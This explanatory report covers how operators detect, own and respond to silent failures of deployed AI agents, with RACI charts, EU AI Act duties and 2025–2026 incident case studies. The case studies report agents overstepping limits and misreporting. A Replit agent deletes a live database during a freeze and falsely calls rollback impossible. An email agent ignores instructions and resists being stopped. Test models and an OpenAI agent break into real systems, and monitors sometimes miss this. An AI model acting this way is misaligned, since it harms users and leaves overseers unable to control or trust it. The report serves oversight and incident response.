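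This judge could still help someone choose which refunds to read, because 73 picked at random would contain fewer than one faulty refund on average. If its flags interrupted people, they would probably stop looking at them after about a week. For half of its flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8 per cent. By the same arithmetic as for sampling, the shop would need about 360 clean runs without a single flag to be 95 per cent confident of that. Mohammadi's 100 clean runs are too few, because the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6 per cent. If 5 per cent of runs were faulty, anywhere from 55 to 100 per cent of the step-by-step judge's flags would be right, compared with about 9 per cent for the judge that read only the reply.

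### Code that passed its tests

Test suites usually provide an automatic check on coding agents' work. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for security weaknesses that these tests miss. They gave 150 Python security tasks to seven agent frameworks and obtained 1,030 usable traces. When the resulting code ran and passed its functional tests, they applied a security scanner and a risk score, which together flagged 252 cases. Manual review confirmed 170 of these as silent failures. In 131 the weakness was clear, and in the other 39 the agent had added a partial defence.

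The agent left out a necessary protection in 82 cases, introduced a new weakness in 52, and added a protection that an attacker could get around in 36. In one task, the agent had to stop attackers from injecting commands through a program's input. It limited the input's length and renamed some variables but kept the unsafe command. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs.

In frameworks with several agents, a security requirement can disappear at the first step. One task called for a program that returns files without letting users reach files outside a permitted folder:

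1. The planner divided the job into reading a file and formatting the response, and didn't mention the folder restriction.
2. The engineer followed the plan and added whatever path the user supplied to the folder's address, without checking where it led.
3. The reviewer confirmed that the program did what the plan described, and approved it.

Each agent did roughly what the previous one had specified, so someone would have had to recheck the original task to notice the missing requirement. Omissions by the planner account for 31 of the 115 failures in multi-agent frameworks, and omissions in a later design step for another 29.

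Bai and colleagues say the reviewer agents rarely flagged the weakness in the confirmed cases. But the 170 cases exclude any weakness that a reviewer caught and the engineer then repaired, so they don't show how good the reviewers were. The study also doesn't show how often coding agents fail silently. It selected tasks for their security relevance and later chose some to fill gaps in its categories, and every framework used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

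On 26 tasks, three or more frameworks left the same kind of weakness, and these make up 107 of the 170 cases. Shared prompts and tasks may partly explain the overlap, but a second framework running the same model would evidently have been a poor check on the first. It would be better to give the reviewer the security requirement from the original task and to scan every file the agents produce. Two of the frameworks, ChatDev and MetaGPT, introduced 27 weaknesses at the design stage, where they also generate unrequested configuration files and other material.

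### Detection rates from deployed agents

There are few measured detection rates from deployed agents. The two most detailed accounts come from the people who run the agents, and no one else has confirmed them.

In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) attributed about 70 per cent of discoveries to people reading the assistant's output, and then tried to automate some of that reading. The resulting observer uses five fixed rules to look for signs seen in past fabrications, such as error codes in text meant for the user. If a rule matches, a language model judges the text, and the program discards its verdict unless it quotes its evidence word for word. On stored examples, the rules caught all six known fabrications but missed all four of a new kind. They raised no false alarms on four sound texts.

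Wu also checked how many of 24 recorded incidents such a reader could have seen. Three were fully visible and five were partly visible. The other 16, such as jobs that never ran, had produced no text for the user.

The observer flagged nothing during 26 days in a trial mode that alerted nobody, or during the 12 recorded days that followed with its alerts switched on. Wu had promised not to count a quiet period as success, and so reports the live precision as undefined. By early October another 56 runs had also flagged nothing. There may have been nothing to find, or the observer may have missed it. The trial mode was still useful, because a run just before the 26 days had raised a false alarm over repeated star ratings in about ten sources, and that alarm would otherwise have recurred every day. The observer also had ten silent failures of its own. For example, on its first day with alerts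 on, its verdicts would have had no effect on the daily quality score, because the program added them after it had written the scoring prompt.

The other account is Zhang and colleagues' study of the food-ordering agent. Their company, Lumivate, used a language-model judge to score test conversations, along with a separate pass-or-fail gate. In one batch, the gate caught two of the nine recurring problems that human reviewers found, and in a batch of 100 conversations it caught none of 23 defects. A test program generated the conversations and favoured difficult cases, so these are not detection rates for real customer conversations.

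A known detection rate can in principle correct a reported failure rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A gate's sensitivity is the share of faulty conversations it catches, and its specificity is the share of sound ones it passes. If a gate with a sensitivity of 20 per cent and a specificity of 100 per cent flags 10 per cent of conversations, the true failure rate is 10 divided by 20, or 50 per cent. If it flags none, the same calculation gives a rate of zero, however many defects people find.

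The gate performed poorly even though the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs over 220 conversations. Of those notes, 114 concerned the customer's cart or order confirmation. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of those 114 under brand voice. The gate used neither the scores nor the notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule, so none of the 125 notes affected its decisions.

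Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detects the defects and recommend connecting it to the gate, but they don't report how many of its notes were correct. The judge's notes flagged a possible bug in 57 per cent of conversations, whereas the two people who labelled 80 conversations found defects in 19 and 11 per cent. If those samples are comparable, most of the notes were false alarms, and a gate that acted on all of them would have blocked many sound conversations.

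## Giving each response an owner

Detecting a failure does no good unless somebody acts on it, as Lumivate's unused bug notes show. An operator therefore has to decide who will respond to each failure in the table and how, preferably before the agent goes live.

### Six duties

Responding to a failure involves several jobs, which often belong to different people. When the shop's refund agent pays a customer £60 twice, someone has to:

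- watch for the failure, by reading the nightly report of mismatches
- stop the agent, or at least stop it from retrying payments
- repair the harm, by recovering the £60
- fix the cause, by giving each refund a unique key
- inform those affected, starting with the customer
- accept the remaining risk, since a few duplicates may still get through, for instance after a key expires

Engineers tend to treat the fourth duty as the whole job. They close the ticket once the unique keys work, even though last month's customers still have the extra money. The outdated refund policy is a worse case, because correcting the text doesn't help the people the agent has already turned away.

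Often nobody is assigned the last duty. Someone at the shop who is senior enough to answer for the losses should make and record any decision that a better check isn't worth the cost. That decision shouldn't fall to the engineer who would otherwise have to build the check.

### RACI charts

Teams often divide such duties with a RACI chart, in which each row is a duty, each column is a role, and letters mark who does what. The people responsible (R) do the work. The person accountable (A) answers for the result and has the final say. Those consulted (C) give advice before a decision, and those informed (I) hear about it afterwards. Several people can share the work, but each row should have exactly one A.

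For the second payment, the shop's chart might look like this:

| Duty | Accounts manager | On-call engineer | Lead engineer | Customer service manager | Director |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch for second payments | A, R | | | | |
| Stop the agent | I | R | A | I | I |
| Recover the money | A, R | | | C | |
| Fix the cause | C | | A, R | | I |
| Tell the customer | C | | | A, R | |
| Accept the remaining risk | C | | C | C | A, R |

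The on-call engineer stops the agent. The lead engineer is accountable for making sure that a switch exists and that everyone on the rota knows how to use it. Nobody has a C in that row, because the agent could make more payments while the engineer waits for advice.

A complete chart can still fail if nobody is available to respond at night. The owner therefore has to be a named person or a role that a rota keeps staffed, rather than a department such as "Engineering". A rota suits urgent duties, but a repair that takes three weeks needs a named person, or each on-call engineer will leave it for the next. The owner also needs a deadline, the authority to act, and a deputy who takes over if the owner doesn't respond.

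It is easy to overlook who has the authority to act. Microsoft's *Establish incident response and post-mortem processes*, a training text, describes an incident at an invented retailer. A new model version made the pricing agent so wordy that it corrupted the price format, and payments failed for 43 minutes. Monitoring detected the problem within two minutes and the rollback took less than five, but the person in charge wasn't sure who could authorise it. Afterwards, a named employee had three days to write rollback instructions that made this clear. The example also assigns decisions, investigation and customer updates to different people. If the first responders can't end a critical incident within an hour, senior engineers join them.

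The University of Georgia's *When an agent owns the work, who is responsible?*, a commentary on a conference talk, argues that responsibility for an agent's work will probably fall to the technology chief. But the work often crosses departments that the technology chief doesn't run, so they may constantly be responsible for work in departments they can't directly change.

The shop can write its owners' powers down in advance:

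| Role | Deputy | May do without asking |
|---|---|---|
| On-call engineer | Lead engineer, after 15 minutes without a reply | Stop the agent or any of its tools |
| Lead engineer | Another senior engineer | Change the agent's code; restart the agent |
| Accounts manager | Senior clerk | Stop all refunds; correct wrong payments |
| Customer service manager | Shift leader | Take over refund decisions; write to customers |
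| Director | Finance director | Accept a risk for up to six months |

Several people can stop refunds, but only the lead engineer or the deputy can restart the agent. This makes sense if an unnecessary stop costs less than an unsafe restart. The shop can also estimate when a stop is worthwhile. At 500 refunds a day, an hour's pause delays about 21 refunds and, if each delay costs £1 in staff time and goodwill, costs £21. If a wrong payment costs £60, pausing is cheaper when the chance of one in the next hour exceeds 21/60, or 35 per cent. These figures are invented, but it's better to debate them before an incident than during one.

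### An owner for looking

When the payment service goes down, the monitoring system can page the on-call engineer, and the response deadline starts. A silent failure triggers no page, so a deadline such as "fix within four hours" never starts. Microsoft's example has this gap. Its second-highest severity level includes agents that give wrong outputs more than 10 per cent of the time and requires a diagnosis within 30 minutes, but the on-call duties in the example don't include regularly measuring how many outputs are wrong.

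A silent failure therefore needs someone assigned to look for it before it needs someone to fix it. The interval between checks usually matters more than the speed of the repair. If someone checks every T days and faults begin at random times, a fault runs for T/2 days on average before anyone sees it, and for T days at worst. If the customer service manager compares the agent's refund policy with the official one every month, an outdated policy will be in use for about 15 days on average before the manager finds it. Checking weekly would cut that average to three and a half days, whereas cutting the repair time from a day to an hour would save less than a day.

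The owner should record every check, including those that find nothing. Otherwise, an owner who stopped checking in March leaves the same record as one who kept checking and found no problems.

With owners, deadlines and stop rules, the six rows might read as follows:

| Failure mode | Who looks, and when | Stop rule | Who repairs the harm | Who fixes the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment service is down | On-call engineer, within 15 minutes of the alert | Three failed payments in a row put all refunds on hold | Customer service manager tells waiting customers the same day | Payment company; lead engineer asks for news every two hours |
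| Orders API ignores the customer filter | Lead engineer, with a test lookup every morning | One order with the wrong customer number stops all refunds | Accounts manager corrects payments within two working days | Lead engineer, before restarting the agent |
| Policy text is outdated | Customer service manager, every Monday and on the day of any change | If the versions differ, staff take over all refusals | Customer service manager reopens refused requests within a week | Customer service manager, the same day |
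| Agent pays a second time after a timeout | Accounts manager, by 10 a.m. | One duplicate ends automatic retries; three in a night stop all refunds | Accounts manager asks for the money back within two working days | Lead engineer, within a week |
| Agent reports a refund that never happened | Accounts manager, by 10 a.m. | After one case, staff approve every confirmation message | Accounts manager pays the same day | Lead engineer, within a week |
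| Nightly reconciliation job never runs | On-call engineer, when the outside alarm calls at 4 a.m. | No refunds if the last comparison is more than 36 hours old | Accounts manager checks the missed nights the same day | Lead engineer, the same day |

The harness should enforce these stop rules wherever it can, because the owner may be asleep. Some rules stop only part of the agent's work. For example, an agent using an old 14-day rule after the limit has changed to 30 days should stop refusing customers, but it can keep paying those who qualify, because they also qualify under the new rule.

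The shop can fill in the owners straight away, although the detection scores have to wait for tests with planted faults.

### Thoughtworks' contracts

Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, recommends assigning an owner to each layer of an agent system. It bases the case for this on a client's healthcare analytics platform, where an agent turns insurance analysts' questions into database queries. A clinical reviewer asked for readmission rates since January 2024 among people with congestive heart failure in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the original US Medicare insurance. The answer looked reasonable, but the reviewer found three mistakes:

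- It included people in original Medicare.
- It used an old list of diagnosis codes that lacked the newer ones for heart failure.
- It started a year too early.

The consultancy's evaluation had missed all three because the query ran and the number was plausible. Thoughtworks traced the answer to faults in two layers that belonged to different teams. One layer held the outdated medical definitions, and the other lacked the information to tell the two kinds of Medicare apart.

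Its operating model divides the path from question to answer into six layers: terminology, routing, the agent's interpretation of the request, the descriptions of the data, the query itself and the result. Each layer has one or more "truth contracts", which state what must be true there. The refund shop could write one for its policy text in the same form:

| Field | Heart-failure codes | Refund policy |
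|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The list matches the approved official revision | The agent uses the rules in force today |
| Measurement | Compare the version and codes with the approved glossary | Compare the version with the official page |
| Tolerance | No missing or retired codes | No difference |
| Owner | The clinical data team | The customer service manager |
| Enforcement | Block the affected data and notify the owner | Send all refusals to staff |

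The designers define each contract's tests and failure code in advance, together with the layer's owner. When a test fails, the harness looks up the code and sends the incident to that owner. The tests run again after a failure in live use and whenever someone changes the system or an official definition. Running them after each change of definition would have caught the shop's outdated refund policy.

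This is a consultancy's account of its own work, and it doesn't name the client or report how many errors the contracts have caught since. It explains only two of the three mistakes. The other, the wrong start date, probably came from a third layer, the agent's interpretation of the request, which may have had another owner.

The contracts work well for finding the owner of a cause, but they cover the other duties less well. The heart-failure contract names a team rather than a person and has no deadline or deputy. It also has no field for who should tell the analysts if they have already used a wrong figure.

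### Who has decided

The monitoring company Splunk surveyed 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering for its *State of Observability 2026* (October 2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, 38 per cent said their organisation had no clearly defined ownership and accountability for monitoring AI. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* describes the same 38 per cent as organisations that hadn't decided which team owns a misbehaving agent. The two descriptions differ slightly, because a company may know who watches an agent without having decided who can stop it.

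Also, 42 per cent said their main difficulty in monitoring AI was that another team was responsible for it. In Help Net Security's example of how this could go wrong, an agent gets stuck in a loop and calls an internal service thousands of times a minute. Engineers see a performance problem and the security team sees what looks like an attack, so each team may investigate the same incident separately.

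The survey also found that 85 per cent thought it important to see when a model invents an answer, while 58 per cent said they could do so effectively. The second figure is self-reported and may be too high. IT-Online's *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (2026) reports that 56 per cent couldn't measure things such as the quality of a model's responses. If everyone answered both questions, at least 14 per cent (58 + 56 − 100) said they could effectively spot invented answers but couldn't measure response quality, two claims that are hard to reconcile.

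Splunk, which belongs to Cisco, sells a product for monitoring agents, so a survey that finds poor monitoring helps its sales. The 38 per cent figure seems less affected by this commercial interest than the other results, since a company can assign an owner without buying anything.

### Duties across companies

Some responses depend on people outside the shop. When the orders API ignores the renamed filter, its supplier can restore the old name. The company that provides the model might be able to train it to detect a wrong customer number, but can't see the shop's bank account. The customer can report a wrong payment, but only after it arrives. Only the shop can both stop the agent and repay the customer, so it should own those duties whoever caused the fault. It can also ask suppliers to announce changes in advance and to provide a contact who answers at night.

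The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. Under the definitions that apply to its *Article 73*, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. A shop that builds an agent on another company's model and runs it under its own name could therefore be both.

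For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the Act's 2024 text requires a design that lets people oversee the system and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This comes close to requiring a response owner, but neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026:

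| System | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, such as in employment or education | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk as part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market or in service by the relevant date | When its design changes significantly |
| Intended for use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The refund agent probably isn't high-risk. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the high-risk uses, which include critical infrastructure, law enforcement and access to essential services.

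Article 73 covers serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to property. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authority as soon as it establishes that the system caused, or probably caused, the incident. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. It is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

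These limits start when someone becomes aware of the failure, so if nobody notices it for 60 days, they start on day 60. After reporting, the provider must investigate and take corrective action. But until it has told the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The owner of the repair should therefore save the traces, prompts and model version before changing anything. That's good practice for the refund shop too, since a hurried repair can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

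It's unclear whether anyone has to file these reports yet. Article 113 of the EU AI Act still sets a general starting date of 2 August 2026, and White & Case says the delay to the Act applies only to Chapter III, which doesn't contain the reporting duty in Article 73. But the postponed part of that chapter includes the rules that define a high-risk system, so the reporting duty may not apply to anything until December 2027. The European Commission took comments on its draft reporting guidance until 7 November 2025, twelve days before it proposed the delay.

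### Agents as first responders

In a RACI chart, an agent can be responsible for some of the work, but a person should remain accountable. Help Net Security reports that in a survey by Splunk, a monitoring vendor, 62 per cent of respondents frequently use agents to find out why a system broke, and more than half can't measure whether the agents are right. Grafana Labs' *AI in observability in 2026* (2026), also a monitoring vendor's survey, found that people value AI's help with diagnosis but worry about letting it act without oversight.

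Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how Claude responds first when the systems that build and test the company's code go wrong. Claude watches the alert channels and applies written rules to decide whether to page the on-call engineer. For example, a rule might be to page if more than 2 per cent of requests fail for over five minutes outside a planned release. Once someone opens an incident, Claude sends subagents to search the logs, measurements and recent changes, then posts an analysis. The median time to the first analysis is 14 minutes, and in the fastest cases Claude identifies the cause within four.

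People keep most of the authority to make changes. Claude can propose a code fix, but an engineer reviews, merges and deploys it. However, one engineer has built a separate agent that runs with his permissions and can automatically expand or roll back the release of new features. Anthropic's starter kit for customers only reads and reports.

Anthropic, which sells this product, acknowledges that Claude isn't always right the first time, but gives no figures for how often the first analysis is correct or how often Claude wrongly decides not to page anyone. In the opening example, about 44 tests had silently stopped running. A colleague noticed they were missing, and Claude then found the cause, a setting that someone had changed that morning. The example shows an agent speeding up the response to a failure that a person had already detected.

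Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, wants agents to take over much more of on-call work. He argues that companies set their alert thresholds high because human attention is scarce. If an agent can investigate cheaply, a company can run thousands of checks, including on weak signals that nobody would wake an engineer for. The agent would fix what it can and page a person with the evidence only when it meets something new. This could expose some silent failures sooner, since a gradual decline often begins as a weak signal. Tane is building a company to sell such a system.

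He suggests starting with the noisiest alert, the one everyone dismisses unread. For two weeks, an agent with read-only access posts its analysis before any engineer looks at the alert, and the team counts how often the engineers reach a different conclusion. This trial is safe and easy to run, but it is a weak test of the agent. If 95 of 100 alerts are false alarms, an agent that dismisses every alert will agree with the engineers 95 times and miss all five real problems. The team should also plant some real faults.

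Tane's plan depends on the agent recognising when it can't handle a problem. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, a reply published the next day, Hochstein (2026) worries that it won't. He expects agents to handle many incidents well, but predicts that one will eventually try to repair a problem it doesn't understand and make it worse. People will join late and have to work out both the original fault and what the agent has done, possibly while it keeps making changes. Hochstein compares this to aviation accidents in which complex automation behaved unexpectedly, and also cites the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. He gives no case of an on-call agent that has failed in this way.

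Research on whether agents notice their own failures gives some support to Hochstein's worry. Kraishan's agents often missed plausible wrong values, and in Rabanser and colleagues' tests, agents' stated confidence was a poor indicator of which open-ended tasks had failed. Neither study tested agents on call, and a broken service produces more explicit errors than a wrong price does. Still, the decision to page a person seems too important to leave entirely to the agent.

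Ordinary code could make that decision for the shop. If refunds are still failing ten minutes after the first alert, or after the agent's first attempt at a repair, the code would page the on-call engineer and block further changes by the agent. The agent also needs its own login, so the engineer can lock the agent out without losing access to the systems that need repair.

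## Incidents of 2025 and 2026: who noticed, how late, and who responded

Six incidents from 2025 and 2026 have enough public dates to compare how long each failure ran before someone who could act found out, and who then responded.

The six cases can show how detection and response go wrong, but not how often, because they aren't a representative sample. The public hears of an incident only if someone notices it and someone talks about it, so the failures that go unnoticed longest are the least likely to appear. A company that knows about an incident may also delay disclosing it. OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks about a group of its agents that had taken over a German wiki, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026).

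| Incident | Start | Who noticed | Silent period | Who could stop it | Who responded | Disputed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a live database | About 18 July 2025 | The user | Probably under a day | The user; Replit | The user; Replit | Who recovered the data |
| An agent deletes a Meta researcher's email | February 2026 | The researcher, as it happened | Very short | The researcher, but only at her computer | The researcher | Why it ignored her instruction |
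| An Amazon cloud service fails while a coding agent works on it | Mid-December 2025 | Unpublished | Unpublished | The engineer using the agent | Amazon | Whether AI was the cause |
| Three faults make Claude's answers worse | 5 August 2025 | Users | About two to four weeks | Anthropic | Anthropic | Whether Anthropic lowered quality on purpose, which it denies |
| Claude models enter real systems during tests | One in January 2026, three from April | Anthropic, in old traces | Six to eight months for the January case | Anthropic; its test partner | Anthropic; its test partner | Whether the test set-up or the model was mainly at fault |
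| OpenAI's agent reaches non-public Medicare files | 19 June 2026 | OpenAI, in old traces | Up to 54 days at OpenAI, 84 at the Australian agency | OpenAI | OpenAI; the Australian government | Whether OpenAI gave notice too late and by the wrong route |

### A deleted database and a false report about recovery

In July 2025, entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with the coding agent from Replit, a software development platform. During a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin posted about it on 18 July, the same date given in the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry, so he probably learned of the loss within a day.

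The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible. According to Vanlightly, Lemkin tried it anyway and got his data back. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post, quotes a news report that credits Replit with the recovery. Both versions may be true, because rollback is a Replit feature. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first, although The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes as something a rollback reverses.

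This is the reverse of a fabricated success, since the agent's false statement made a recoverable loss look permanent. Someone who trusted it might have given up on data that was still there. The person responsible for repairing the harm needs to know beforehand how recovery works, and preferably to have tried it, because the agent that caused the loss is a poor source of that information. The AI Incident Database also lists fabricated test results and fake data in the same case, so this very loud incident included silent failures too.

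Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund (SFist, 2025). He also announced better rollback and separate databases for development and live use. The separation is the more important repair, because an agent can't delete a live database it has no access to, whereas the freeze evidently relied on the agent to obey it.

### An owner who couldn't stop the agent

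Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had spent weeks testing an OpenClaw agent on a low-stakes inbox, where it performed well. In February 2026 she connected it to her main inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent deleted more than 200 emails anyway.

Yue, a Meta AI director, watched an OpenClaw agent delete her emails. She had the authority to stop it but couldn't do so from her phone. In a post that drew nearly 10 million views, according to Fortune (2026), she wrote that she had to run to the computer hosting the agent. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, also records repeated attempts to stop it remotely.

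A response owner therefore needs a stop control that works from wherever they are likely to be and doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. If the only remote control is a chat message, the agent has to read it and act on it, and an agent that is already ignoring an instruction may not do so.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue attributed the incident to context compaction. When a long session fills the model's input space, the agent compresses the earlier material, and an instruction can get lost. Yue had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find beforehand, but said she hadn't worked out whether she had missed one.

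If compaction was the cause, the weeks of success on the test inbox were weak evidence that the agent would follow the instruction on the main inbox. A test inbox too small to fill the model's input can't reveal a failure that begins when the input is full. Testing for that failure would have required giving the agent the same instruction with thousands of emails.

### Amazon's 13 hours

The Financial Times reported in 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was involved in a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, the agent deleted and recreated a system customers used. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people because Amazon never published its internal report.

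Amazon instead says the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or a manual action. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon also objects to the word "outage".

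The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because both describe an agent that could do too much because its operator could. In the newspaper's text, reposted on a forum as *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*, employees say that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

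In a failure table, the deletion would be the failure mode and the permissions would be a cause. Amazon is probably right that another tool with the same permissions could have done the same damage. But if the company had entered only "misconfigured role" in the table, it might have corrected one engineer's access and left every other agent with whatever access its operator had. TechRadar reports that Amazon added numerous safeguards afterwards, which suggests it treated the problem as wider than one engineer.

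The interruption lasted 13 hours, but no published source gives the time before somebody noticed. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries and offers this as a sign that the effect was small, which may be correct. It also means that customer complaints would not have alerted Amazon to the fault during those 13 hours.

### Worse answers with no error

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is the most detailed public account. On 5 August 2025, the company began sending about 0.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. Users still got answers, but some answers were worse. Software changes on 25 and 26 August introduced two other faults. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and the other interfered with how the model chose its next word.

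Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August, a routine change to how it spread requests among servers made the first fault much worse. The share of misdirected requests reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Persistent complaints led the company to investigate by late August, and it repaired or reversed the faults on its own service between 2 and 16 September.

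Anthropic's evaluations had missed the decline. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores the final result can look normal. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which looked like random variation. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, particularly those that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

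Reading more conversations might not have helped much in early August. With 0.8 per cent of requests misdirected, a reviewer would have had to read 373 random replies to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one from a misdirected request, and would still have had to recognise it as unusually bad. In the worst hour, reading 18 replies would have given the same chance.

The fault also affected a larger share of users than of requests. By 9 September, Anthropic had told users that the problem affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests (quoted in Willison, *Anthropic status*, 2025). But about 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, its coding agent, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the original, so some users were affected much more than average. An agent that sends dozens of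 requests in one task would be especially likely to encounter the fault.

A workaround that engineers added in December 2024 for a related problem had hidden one of the faults. They removed it on 26 August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause, and this exposed the deeper fault. An analyst who looked only at past incidents would have had no reason to suspect that fault.

Anthropic handled the whole response. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the case as resolved on 17 September. The company promised evaluations that can better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run them continuously on the live service. It still asks users to report problems.

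### Tests that reached real companies

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic found that some of its models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environments, had left the models connected without either company knowing.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its security tests that day. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, and on 27 July it notified the organisations. The two it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic published its report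 on 30 July. The Reuters story in Daily Maverick, *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), gives the same dates.

Finding the failures took two days, though they had been in the traces for up to 16 weeks. In some of those traces, the model had concluded in writing that the system it had reached was real. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to alert someone. Anthropic lists real-time monitoring and a check of every internet connection among the measures that could have helped.

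One outside safeguard responded quickly. A model had published harmful software on PyPI, a public registry, and the registry's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had run it. The registry had a loud signal, but Anthropic learned what had happened only when it read the traces.

The July count also missed an incident, because the first review had overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. This fourth incident took place in January 2026. Anthropic found it in August while collecting traces for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and disclosed it in a later assessment. To its credit, Anthropic then searched about 481 million traces, with Claude reading the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other incident as severe.

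Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It now says the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that they acted recklessly. This affects who should fix the problem, because the people who isolate a test environment aren't usually the people who train the model. Anthropic still believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. METR has agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks.

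According to the revised account, Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have missed one of the three main incidents because they classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in tests, but the company ran those tests after it knew what to look for.

### Three months to reach the prime minister

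Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the Hugging Face incident also led OpenAI to review its own records. OpenAI found that an agent had gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent had been researching medical spending for an internal evaluation, so anyone who saw its answer may have seen only a completed task.

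Australian officials date the access to 18 June 2026. Documents tabled in parliament in November put it at around four or five in the morning of 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of what followed:

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
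| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security bodies have been told | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces the incident | 97 |

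Most of the delay occurred before the email. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the access and at least another 29 to report it. It attributes the second gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The review covered billions of runs, so there was a lot to check. But Services Australia needed only five days from the email to confirm the weakness, and it had no warning that the portal needed repair until OpenAI told it.

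Three days after identifying its incidents, Anthropic notified the organisations it could reach. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Anthropic's initial review was much smaller, but it shows that a company can send a first warning before it finishes investigating.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the channel OpenAI used as well as the delay. The email went to a real address for reporting security problems, which an outside researcher might well have used, but OpenAI was the company whose agent had entered the portal, and it was writing to a government. A phone call to a senior official would have avoided the day and a half in which the email sat unread, though it wouldn't have made up for the previous 29 days.

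The government had its own delays. Services Australia informed the national signals intelligence agency on 15 September, but Prime Minister Albanese's office heard only at the weekend, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese also wanted investigators to find out why government systems hadn't detected the access. Neither the company running the agent nor the agency running the portal seems to have known about the access for nearly eight weeks.

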